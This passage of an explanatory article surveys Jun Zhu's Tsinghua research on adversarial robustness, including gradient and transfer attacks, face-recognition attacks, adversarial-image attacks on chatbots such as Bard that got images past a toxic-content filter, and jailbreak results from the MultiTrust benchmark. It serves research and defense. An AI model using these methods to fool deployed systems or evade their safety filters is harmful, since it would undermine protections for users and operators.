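# Jun Zhu on adversarial robustness and trustworthy AI in China

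## Who is Jun Zhu, and what is adversarial robustness?

Jun Zhu (朱军) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on machine learning. Much of his group's research concerns adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The changes to an image can be too small for a person to notice. Zhu's group designs both these attacks and defenses against them. He also co-founded the AI security company RealAI and the video-generation company Shengshu, and with Bo Zhang and Hang Su he proposed "third-generation AI", a plan to combine knowledge-driven and data-driven methods.

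Jun Zhu is a common name. dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, uses numbers to distinguish at least thirteen researchers who share it, and the Tsinghua professor is number 0001. His list there includes papers on attacks and image generation, but also a 2024 article on recycling construction waste that is almost certainly by a different Jun Zhu.

### Career

Zhu writes on his web page that he earned his bachelor's (2005), master's (2007) and doctorate (2009) in computer science at Tsinghua, with Bo Zhang as his thesis adviser. He spent about three of his student years at Microsoft Research Asia. From 2009 to 2011 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked with the machine-learning researcher Eric Xing. He returned to Tsinghua in September 2011 and has held its Bosch AI professorship since 2022. He also held an adjunct post at Carnegie Mellon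 from 2015 to 2018.

Zhu's biographies give different current titles depending on their age. The newest official one, dated 31 May (Tsinghua University, 2026), lists him as Bosch AI Professor, Associate Dean of Tsinghua's Wuqiong (AI) College, and a Fellow of the ACM, the IEEE and the AAAI. It credits him with more than 60,000 citations. He also co-directs the Tsinghua Statistical Artificial Intelligence and Learning group, according to a department notice (Tsinghua University, 2024).

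### From Bayesian models to diffusion models

Zhu's early work was in Bayesian machine learning, not security. A Bayesian model uses a probability distribution to represent its unknowns, whereas an ordinary neural network learns a single value for each parameter. The distribution before any data is called the prior, and the distribution after updating on the data is called the posterior.

His best-known early model, *MedLDA* (Zhu, Ahmed and Xing, 2009), is a topic model for text. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over words. At the time, people often classified documents in two stages, first fitting the topics and then giving each document's mixture to a classifier. But topics that describe the words well may not distinguish the categories. *MedLDA* merged the two stages into one optimization that fits the words and also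 penalizes the model when a document's correct category doesn't score above every wrong one by a set margin. Documents near the boundary between categories therefore shift the topics toward distinctions that are useful for classification.

On 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online postings, MedLDA described the computer-graphics postings mainly with two distinctive topics, while the plain topic model spread them over many. MedLDA also classified postings better than the two-stage method, although across all twenty categories the gains were large only with about 80 topics or more. It predicted movie-review ratings only slightly better than an existing supervised topic model.

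Regularized Bayesian inference, or RegBayes, generalizes the idea. Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012), in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*, began from the fact that Bayes' rule is itself the answer to an optimization problem. Write π for the prior over models M, D for the data and q for a candidate posterior. The ordinary Bayesian posterior is the q that minimizes

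KL(q‖π) − E_q[log p(D | M)],

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far q has moved from the prior, and the second term rewards models that make the data likely. Once the rule has this form, one can add further terms or constraints on q, such as MedLDA's classification margin. Without RegBayes, a modeler who wanted the posterior to have some property had to choose a prior and hope that it carried through. RegBayes imposes the property directly, and the result may be a distribution that no choice of prior and ordinary updating would produce.

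Such models were hard to program, so the group built *ZhuSuan*, a Python library named after the Chinese word for the abacus (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2017). It lets users combine neural networks with Bayesian inference without deriving every equation by hand. The paper also links the two halves of Zhu's career. Shi, Chen and colleagues note that deterministic networks are vulnerable to adversarial attack, and attribute this partly to the networks' failure to model uncertainty. They offered this explanation as motivation for the work and ran no attacks to test it.

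The same way of thinking also shaped work on diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data by removing the noise step by step. Early ones needed hundreds or thousands of steps per image. Each step draws from a bell curve whose width earlier researchers had set by hand. In *Analytic-DPM*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that the best width has an exact formula and can be estimated from an already trained model. Using this width, 50 steps or fewer produced images about as good as those from the full process, a speedup of 20 to 80 times. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

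*DPM-Solver* (2022) reduced the number of network evaluations further, to between 10 and 20, again with no retraining. Generating an image from a diffusion model amounts to solving a differential equation with two parts, a linear function of the current image and the output of the neural network. General-purpose solvers approximate both parts. DPM-Solver needs fewer evaluations because it computes the linear part exactly and approximates only the network's part.

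*ProlificDreamer* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes three-dimensional scenes from a text description, using a diffusion model trained only on two-dimensional images. The standard method adjusted a single scene until its views from every side were plausible under the image model, and the results tended to be garish, too smooth and similar to one another. *ProlificDreamer* took a Bayesian approach, treating the scene as a random variable and fitting a distribution of scenes, represented in practice by up to four samples. The paper showed that the older method is the special case in which the distribution shrinks to a single point. Zhu's group later used diffusion models as defenses too.

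### Students

Zhu's former students now lead much of this work. Yinpeng Dong, who has contributed to most of the group's robustness research, finished his doctorate under Zhu in 2022 and has been an assistant professor at Tsinghua's College of AI since February 2025, according to his university staff page. Tianyu Pang has worked on robustness since at least 2017, when Shi and colleagues cited his method for training models to resist adversarial examples. He was still publishing with Zhu in 2025, on attacks against face recognition.

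In generative modeling, Chongxuan Li was co-corresponding author with Zhu on Analytic-DPM and ProlificDreamer. ProlificDreamer (2023) lists him at the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University of China. Fan Bao, first author of Analytic-DPM, listed affiliations with both Tsinghua and Shengshu in 2023. Jianfei Chen, another former student and a co-author of ZhuSuan, works with Zhu on making large models more efficient to train and run.

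### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers call the largest change an attacker may make the perturbation budget, written ε. A common choice for images is 8/255 of the full range of each color value. Digital images usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each one by at most 8, and can change all of them at once.

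Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs, which is the usual position of someone attacking a commercial product. Black-box attacks are practical because adversarial examples made on one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. An attacker can build an example on their own model and then try it on the target.

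The simplest white-box attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input and x′ is the adversarial example. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and training is meant to reduce it. The gradient ∇L, taken with respect to the input, shows how raising each pixel value would change the loss. The sign function keeps the direction of that change and discards its size. Every pixel value then moves by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss.

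The attack needs only one gradient computation, yet it caused many errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 of the range made a simple classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test images. A stronger network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This budget is large, but the images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the altered digits. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32. The error rates differ little even though the largest budget is sixteen times the smallest, which suggests that a single straight step makes poor use of a large budget.

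### Why tiny changes add up

A worked example shows why the attack is powerful. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the image "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

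Changing one input by the full budget shifts the score by about 0.0003, which is nothing. But an attacker who wants a higher score can raise each input that has a positive weight and lower each input that has a negative one. All 150,528 contributions then point the same way, and the score moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47.

Now let a coin flip decide the direction of each change. About half the changes push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. What remains typically grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

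√150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12.

The two altered images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but one shifts the score almost 400 times as far as the other. This is why a model can withstand random noise but fail under an attack of the same size.

Whether a shift of 47 is large depends on how widely the scores of ordinary images spread. If pixel values were independent, varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 and were unrelated to the weights, scores would typically spread by about 1. Real images don't fit these assumptions, so this is only a rough yardstick, but 47 exceeds it by a wide margin. The shift also depends on image size. With the same weights and budget, a 28-by-28 grayscale digit has only 784 inputs, and the aligned shift is about 0.25. The budget for each pixel stays fixed as images get larger, but the number of small changes that add up grows.

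For a linear classifier, FGSM is the best possible attack within the budget, because the gradient's signs follow the signs of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them to behave almost linearly to make them easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this in trained networks, which are made up of many regions that are each exactly linear. An image and its FGSM counterpart usually lay in different regions, and the network bent more along the attack direction than along a random one. So the arithmetic explains why having many inputs helps an attacker, but does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

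### Training against the attack

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of them, and generated new adversarial examples as the model changed. On MNIST, the network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants, much as one would expect from the coin-flip calculation.

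Their experiment also measured transferability. Adversarial examples made on the original network fooled the newly trained one 19.6% of the time, and those made on the newly trained network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. Adversarial training made transfer harder but did not stop it.

Researchers usually report such results as robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An error rate of 17.9% is a robust accuracy of 82.1%, but only against one-step FGSM at a budget of 0.25. An attack that takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one may cause far more errors in the same network.

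## How do his group's attacks work, and what have they shown?

Much of the attack research from Zhu's group concerns black-box attacks that rely on transferability. In 2017 such attacks faced a trade-off. One-step FGSM transferred to some extent but often failed even on the model it was built on. An iterative attack, which takes several smaller steps, almost always fooled the attacker's own model but transferred less well. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017; Zhu was the corresponding author) largely removed this trade-off with a small change to the iterative attack. The resulting method is known as MI-FGSM.

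### The momentum attack

MI-FGSM keeps a running total of past gradients, g, which starts at zero. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image and divides it by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so that no single step dominates because its gradient happened to be large. The attacker then adds the result to the running total:

g′ = μg + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁

The number μ sets how much of the old total carries over. Every pixel value then moves by a fixed amount α in the direction given by the sign of the new total:

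x′ = x + α·sign(g′)

The step size α is ε/T, where ε is the perturbation budget and T is the number of steps, so no pixel value can change by more than ε. Setting the momentum decay factor μ to 0 gives the plain iterative attack.

To see the difference in a single pixel, suppose μ is 1 and the pixel's normalized gradient is +0.6 at the first step and −0.4 at the second.

| Step | Normalized gradient | Plain attack | Running total | Momentum attack |
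|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | up by α | 0.6 | up by α |
| 2 | −0.4 | down by α | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | up by α |

The plain attack has returned the pixel to its original value, while the momentum attack has raised it by 2α. Momentum doesn't fix the direction forever: another gradient of −0.4 would bring the total to −0.2, and the pixel would then move down. (In a real image the normalized gradients are far smaller, because their absolute values must sum to 1 across all the pixels, but only their relative sizes matter here.)

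Dong and colleagues argued that networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories, but that each also has small pockets of error that the others don't share. A plain iterative attack easily ends up in one of these pockets. Its result then fools little besides the attacker's own model, much as an overfitted model does well only on its training data. In their account, a running total helps against other models because it smooths the attack's path and makes this less likely. Consistent with that, successive steps of MI-FGSM pointed in more similar directions than those of the plain attack. As the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, the plain attack also fooled other models less often, while MI-FGSM's success rate against them stayed high.

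They also offered a less interesting explanation, which is that the total change to the image is larger when fewer pixels reverse direction, even though each pixel stays within the same budget. Either effect, or both, could explain the results.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that every model classified correctly before the attack. The budget was 16/255, twice the common 8/255. These are the success rates for adversarial examples built on a network called Inception v3:

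| Target model | FGSM | Plain iterative | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3 after adversarial training | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |

Momentum at least doubled the plain attack's success on each of the black-box targets in the table. Adversarial training still stopped most of the attacks, so the group also tried attacking several models at once. The attacker averages the models' logits (the raw scores a network converts into probabilities) and runs MI-FGSM on the average. An example that fools several models is more likely to exploit a weakness they share.

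With three ordinary models as the source, MI-FGSM fooled a fourth between 69.6% and 87.9% of the time, depending on which model the researchers held out. The plain iterative attack on the same averages succeeded 43.5% to 72.1% of the time. With six models as the source and an adversarially trained model held out, MI-FGSM succeeded 23.3% to 40.3% of the time, against 9.9% to 18.7% for the plain attack. The adversarially trained models had been among the most robust available for ImageNet. They still resisted most examples, but an attacker now had a realistic chance of fooling them without inspecting or querying them.

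### The NeurIPS 2017 competition

Researchers can easily overstate the strength of their own attack when they choose the defenses to test it on. A competition that Google Brain organized for the NeurIPS conference in 2017 gave a more independent test. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes one track for attacks that cause any error, one for attacks that produce a particular wrong label, and one for defenses. The organizers ran the attacks against the defenses on 5,000 secret images, with perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. Attackers could not query the defenses. Zhu co-wrote the paper with the organizers and members of other leading teams.

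TSAIL, the Tsinghua team that included Zhu, Dong and Pang, won all three tracks. The final round had 91 entries in the track for attacks meant to cause any error, 65 in the track for attacks meant to produce a particular label, and 107 in the defense track.

| Track | TSAIL's score | Runner-up | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, any error | 78.2% | 77.7% | 34.6% |
| Attack, particular label | 40.2% | 36.9% | 20.0% |
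| Defense | 95.3% | 92.4% | 77.3% |

Attacks are scored by their success rate across all defenses and images, and defenses by their accuracy across all attacks and the same images. MI-FGSM, applied to groups of models, won both attack tracks. A denoiser, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification, won the defense track.

The margin in the any-error track was only half a percentage point, and the averages hide poor worst-case results. TSAIL's attack succeeded 13.6% of the time against the defense that resisted it best, while the runner-up's lowest success rate was 34.1%. TSAIL's defense fell to 11.8% accuracy against the most damaging attack. The defense with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, ranked 24th. A real attacker can choose the method that works best on a given target, so for security the worst case arguably matters more than the ranking.

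The team reported that adversarial examples designed to produce a particular label did not transfer between models, so it attacked several widely used public models directly. The 40.2% result probably reflects how many defenses were built on those same models, more than an ability to make an unfamiliar model give a chosen label.

Other researchers soon improved on the winning attack. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced a step that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, which makes the result depend less on exact pixel positions. The average success rate against leading competition defenses and official baselines was 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for MI-FGSM. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still presents the momentum step as one of the typical methods that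 new attacks build on.

### Attacking defended models and saving queries

Defended models remained harder to fool. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) suggested that ordinary networks tend to rely on similar parts of an image and defended ones on different parts, so a perturbation that fits an ordinary network closely may not work on a defended one. The group therefore looked for one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Shifts of up to 7 pixels in each direction give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. But image networks respond almost identically to such small shifts, so the attacker can compute one gradient and blur it, giving nearby shifts more weight than distant ones, and get nearly the same result as averaging all 225. The group combined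 the blurring with momentum and random resizing, and built examples on four undefended models with a budget of 16/255. These fooled eight defenses 82% of the time on average, compared with about 62% without the blurring. One of the eight was the denoiser with which Zhu's team had won the defense track.

Transfer alone gives an attacker no way to correct a bad guess. If the target returns numerical scores, the attacker can instead estimate its gradient through queries: nudge the image in a random direction, see how much the loss changes, and average over many directions. This is wasteful, because an ImageNet input has up to about 270,000 values and almost every random direction is nearly unrelated to the gradient. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, tilted the random directions toward the gradient of a substitute model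 that the attacker owns:

u = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·r

Here v is the direction of the substitute's gradient, r is a random direction perpendicular to it, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the tilt. The paper derives the best λ from how closely the substitute's gradient matches the target's, which the attacker can estimate with a few extra queries. When the match is very good, λ is 1 and the attacker uses the substitute's gradient alone. When the match is no better than chance, the attacker searches random directions perpendicular to that gradient. Against Inception v3, the method reduced the average number of queries per successful attack from 1,309 to 745, while the success rate rose from 97.7% to 98.1%.

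The substitute helped most at the start of an attack and less as the image changed, which is why a fixed λ did worse. The method, known as P-RGF, also needs a target that returns enough information to calculate the loss, so this version would not work against a service that returns only a label.

### Faces and driving

Attacks on face recognition are more serious because people use it to authorize payments and cross borders. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a face verification model compares two photographs. It turns each into a list of numbers and accepts them as the same person if the distance between the lists is below a threshold. An attacker can increase the distance to avoid recognition (dodging) or reduce it to pass as someone else (impersonation).

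*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 ordinary face models, nine defended ones and commercial services from Microsoft and Tencent. The ordinary models were 98.2% to 99.7% accurate on a standard test of face pairs. But in white-box attacks with repeated small steps, the median change needed to fool them was less than 2/255 per pixel value, for both dodging and impersonation. More accurate models were not clearly more robust. Network architecture affected robustness more than the loss function used in training did, and small networks designed for phones were less robust than larger ones.

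Adversarial training was the strongest defense in the study, raising the median change needed to about 10/255. But its standard form lowered accuracy on unaltered faces to 91.3%. That error rate of almost 9%, compared with less than 2% for the undefended models, would be a serious problem for a payment system.

For black-box attacks, Yang and colleagues found that face models rely on different parts of the face, so perturbations transfer poorly between them. They adapted MI-FGSM by covering small random patches around facial landmarks, such as the eyes and nose, at each step. This kept the attack from depending too heavily on any one feature, and it transferred better. They tested the Microsoft and Tencent services with examples built this way on four public models, and judged that neither service had acceptable robustness. The benchmark alters digital images directly, so it doesn't show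 how well an attack works when a camera captures the face, as the attack in RealAI's glasses demonstration had to.

The group's 2023 benchmark for 3D object detection in driving, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, tests detectors on natural corruptions such as bad weather and sensor noise, and includes no attacks. A 3D detector locates cars, pedestrians and other objects in the space around a vehicle. Fog isn't designed to exploit a particular model's gradients, so natural corruptions differ from attacks much as random changes differ from aligned ones in the earlier arithmetic. Robustness to either kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to the other, so a carmaker would need evidence on both. For example, a detector that copes well with snow may still fail against a much smaller change that someone has designed for it.

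### From image classifiers to chatbots

Image input gave attackers a new way to attack chatbots. A multimodal model typically passes an image through a vision encoder, a network that converts the picture into numbers the language model can use. These encoders have the same weaknesses as image classifiers. In September 2023 Dong, Zhu and seven co-authors released *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, a study of commercial chatbots whose internals they could not access.

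They built adversarial examples on public models in two ways. One changed the numbers that vision encoders produced for an image. The other targeted whole multimodal models through the descriptions they wrote. Altering the encoder's numbers worked better: Bard described the picture wrongly 22% of the time, against 10% for the attack on descriptions and 0% for unaltered images. On their code page, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Attack Bard*, gave rates for other systems too:

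| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | 22% |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 26% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 45% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 86% |

They also got images past Bard's toxic-content detector 36% of the time. The table is weak evidence about which company took more care, because an attack's success depends partly on how closely the target resembles the models the attacker used to build the examples. The companies hadn't disclosed enough to separate that effect from deliberate defenses.

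Press coverage stressed the attacks' criminal uses. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists’ attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* reported a warning from Zhu and Su that criminals could exploit such flaws to produce harmful content, and noted that the paper did not detail how. The main experiment measured a milder failure, wrong descriptions of pictures. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still cited the 22% figure as evidence that attackers can manipulate closed models through images despite strong text filters. That general point may well hold, but the figures describe systems from 2023 that their developers have long since replaced.

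### MultiTrust

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests multimodal models for a much wider range of failures than wrong captions. Zhu and Dong were the corresponding authors, and both also listed RealAI as an affiliation. The benchmark covers five aspects of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. It has 32 tasks and about 23,000 image-text pairs, and the researchers ran it on 21 models, four proprietary and 17 open-source.

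Some tasks test dangers in the image, such as an adversarial perturbation. Others add a relevant or irrelevant picture to a text-only task to see whether the picture's mere presence changes the model's behavior. Earlier benchmarks had mostly left this out.

Adding an image made a large difference in one privacy task, in which the researchers asked models for personal information that had appeared earlier in a conversation. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, refused 51% of the time when the conversation was text only, 25.7% with an irrelevant image attached, and 1.5% with a relevant one. A developer who had tested only the text version would have badly overestimated how well the model protects personal information when an image is attached.

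Training a language model to handle images can also weaken its safety alignment. MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 both had versions built on Llama 2, a language model already trained to refuse harmful requests. MiniGPT-4 kept the language model frozen, while mPLUG-Owl2 trained it further. The further training seems to have helped perception, since mPLUG-Owl2 correctly identified risks in pictures 81% of the time, against 43% for MiniGPT-4. But harmful requests written as text inside an image succeeded 34.5% of the time on mPLUG-Owl2 and 1.5% on MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4 refused 79.5% of these requests, so failure to read the text can't be the main reason so few succeeded. However, this was a comparison of existing products rather than a controlled experiment, and the two models differ in other ways.

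Proprietary models did better overall. In the jailbreaking tests, which try to get around a model's safety training, GPT-4V and Claude 3 refused nearly all the harmful requests, while many advanced open models often complied. Adversarial examples cut most models' accuracy at describing simple objects from over 90% to below 20%. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong object, more than half the models named it over 50% of the time.

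Two open models, CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, resisted these perturbations much better. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the models' unusual and larger vision encoders, which had little in common with the models used to build the attack. The advantage can disappear once an attacker also uses these encoders to build the attack, so part of the apparent robustness came from that difference. Anyone can download the encoders because the models are open.

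Other measures improved some of the five aspects, but no measure improved all of them. Starting from a well-aligned language model improved safety and privacy, especially if developers left it frozen. Fine-tuning on data generated by GPT-4V and training on human feedback also helped, but the gains depended on how well the data covered the problem, and the training could introduce new biases.

*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) extends the benchmark to include such remedies. The new version, MultiTrust-X, sorts its tests by aspect of trustworthiness, type of multimodal risk and type of mitigation. The paper again found that open models trailed proprietary ones, and it described the link between general capability and trustworthiness as limited. In the 2024 benchmark, the correlation between the two was 0.60. More capable models tended to be more trustworthy, but a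 high score on a general benchmark was a poor substitute for testing safety, privacy or robustness directly.

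## Have his group's defenses held up?

Most of the group's early defenses have not held up. Outside researchers designed attacks against four that Zhu's group published between 2017 and 2019. The attacks cut accuracy to 0% or close to it for three of them, and showed that the fourth gave its model almost no extra protection. The group's work on adversarial training brought smaller gains, but these were measured with stricter tests.

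### The denoiser

The denoiser that won the defense track of the 2017 competition is a neural network. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a denoiser to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, this removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

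Liao and colleagues traced the failure to what they called error amplification. Each layer of the classifier enlarges the small perturbation that remains, until the last layers respond almost as they would to the uncleaned image. They therefore changed what the denoiser learns to minimize. Write x for the original image, x̂ for the cleaned one and f for the output of one of the classifier's last layers. The new training loss is

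|f(x̂) − f(x)|

where the old one was |x̂ − x|. The cleaned image may now differ from the original as long as the classifier responds to both in the same way. In fact, the cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones, so the network was partly adding helpful perturbations of its own. Accuracy at 16/255 rose to 69.2%, at a cost of half a percentage point on unaltered images. An adversarially trained model reached 58.0% on the same test. The competition entry put a denoiser in front of each of four classifiers and averaged their outputs.

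These tests left out an important kind of attacker, one who takes the defense into account. Liao and colleagues called some of their attacks white-box, but they conceded in a footnote that "oblivious" would be more accurate, because the attacker knew the classifier but ignored the denoiser in front of it.

Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran the missing test in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. They treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and computed gradients through both, using projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeats small gradient steps and keeps the result within the budget. Accuracy fell to 0% at 4/255, a quarter of the largest budget in the original tests. The attack could also produce a randomly chosen wrong label every time. It needed no new technique because the denoiser is an ordinary network with usable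 gradients.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker knows. Liao and colleagues considered black-box attacks the more realistic threat. Athalye and Carlini answered that even a black-box attacker may know what kind of defense is in place, and that in their experience defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too. The blurred-gradient attack from Zhu's own group supports their view, since it was built to get past defenses it had no access to, including the denoiser.

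### Cheaper alternatives to adversarial training

Adversarial training is slow and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In 2019, Tianyu Pang, Zhu and their co-authors proposed three defenses that take less computation and tested them mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

One of the group's defenses averages the predictions of several networks. This helps little if the networks are similar, because an adversarial example for one will transfer to the rest. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained the networks to differ only in the probabilities they give to wrong labels. Suppose three networks classify a picture of a dog. All should give "dog" the highest probability, but each should spread the remaining probability over a different three of the nine wrong labels. A perturbation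 that pushes one network toward "cat" should then have less effect on the others. The training loss measures diversity by treating each network's wrong-label probabilities as a vector and computing the volume the vectors span, which is largest when they are at right angles. A second term keeps some probability on the wrong labels, since otherwise the networks would all put everything on "dog" and there would be no differences to measure. With perturbations limited to 0.01 of the pixel range, about a third of the common 8/255 limit, accuracy under the PGD attack rose from 23.4% to 48.4%. Accuracy on unaltered images also improved slightly.

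The Max-Mahalanobis center loss changes how a single network arranges its internal features. An ordinary classifier learns only to score the right label above the others, which leaves the features of each category scattered. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fixed one center per category before training, with the centers as far apart in angle as possible. The network then minimizes

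½‖z − μ‖²

where z is the image's feature vector and μ is the center for its correct category. At test time the nearest center decides the label. The hope was that dense clusters would give the network enough nearby examples to learn stable answers. Accuracy at 8/255 was 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for ordinary training, and accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. Adversarial training was still far ahead, with 47.8% to 53.9% depending on the version.

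*Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019) is applied only when a trained model classifies images. It blends the input with clean images, classifies each blend and averages the results. If the input makes up 60% of each blend, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 4.8/255. The method suits models trained on blended images, because their outputs change smoothly from one image to another. On a model that already had some adversarial training, accuracy at 8/255 rose from 42.5% to 63.3% when the attacker ignored the defense, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.7% to 84.2%.

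An earlier method was meant to detect and reject adversarial examples. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to spread probability evenly over the wrong labels, which gathers normal images into narrow regions of its feature space. They then rejected any input that fell outside those regions. They also tested an attack aimed at the detector. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed a typical change of 3.9 levels per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 1.3 under ordinary training. They judged this noise visible to people, but it is only about half the change that the common budget of 8/255 allows at every pixel.

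### What adaptive attacks found in 2020

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defense. By 2020 nearly every new defense paper included one, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. All thirteen had passed review at leading conferences, so the problem extended far beyond Zhu's group. Three were the 2019 defenses above, but the study did not include the detector.

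| Defense | Budget | Earlier accuracy | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss | 0.031 (about 8/255) | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

The ensemble's apparent strength came mostly from attacks that stopped too soon. Pang and colleagues had tested it with ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. At that step size, a pixel starting from its original value can reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go the same way. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Taking 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Repeating the attack from new random starting points reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves back toward the original, reduced it to zero.

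The original results contained warning signs. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model, which was implausible for a method that needs so little computation. The attacks were also less varied than they looked. Three of them, including the group's own MI-FGSM, were closely related, so when one failed the others were likely to fail too.

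The two papers give different accounts of how the center loss was originally tested. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the test used only standard attacks, which follow the gradient of the usual classification loss. Those attacks work badly here because the top label's score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Converting the scores to probabilities turns −200 into about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient can vanish as a result. But Pang and colleagues describe attacks on the distance to the centers, which would avoid this problem.

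If they did run those attacks, geometry may explain the gap. Features pushed away from their own center can move outward and still be closer to it than to any other center. Tramèr and colleagues instead pushed the features toward each of the nine wrong centers in turn, so they needed only one of nine attempts to work.

Mixup inference chooses its blends at random, so an attacker faces a slightly different model each time. The original adaptive attack built several complete perturbations and then averaged them, which rarely produces a strong attack if each one is weak. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the random blends at every step, so that each step followed a more stable gradient. Under their attack, the model's accuracy was 43.9%, only 1.4 points higher than without the defense, and more steps would probably have eliminated the difference. The defense also lowers accuracy on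 unaltered images by more than five points and requires the model to classify many blends of every picture.

Diverse ensembles or tighter feature clusters may still help in some form, although the published tests could not show that they do. Tramèr and colleagues did not conclude that the ideas were worthless.

### Adversarial training and stricter tests

Adversarial training has a similar problem, because a model can learn to resist one attack and little else. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* that a model trained on one-step FGSM examples was 79.9% accurate against FGSM but 0.1% accurate against 20-step PGD.

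Where standard adversarial training looks for the single worst perturbation δ of each training image, Dong and colleagues looked for a whole distribution p of harmful ones. For each image x, their method chooses the p that maximizes

E[L(x + δ)] + λH(p)

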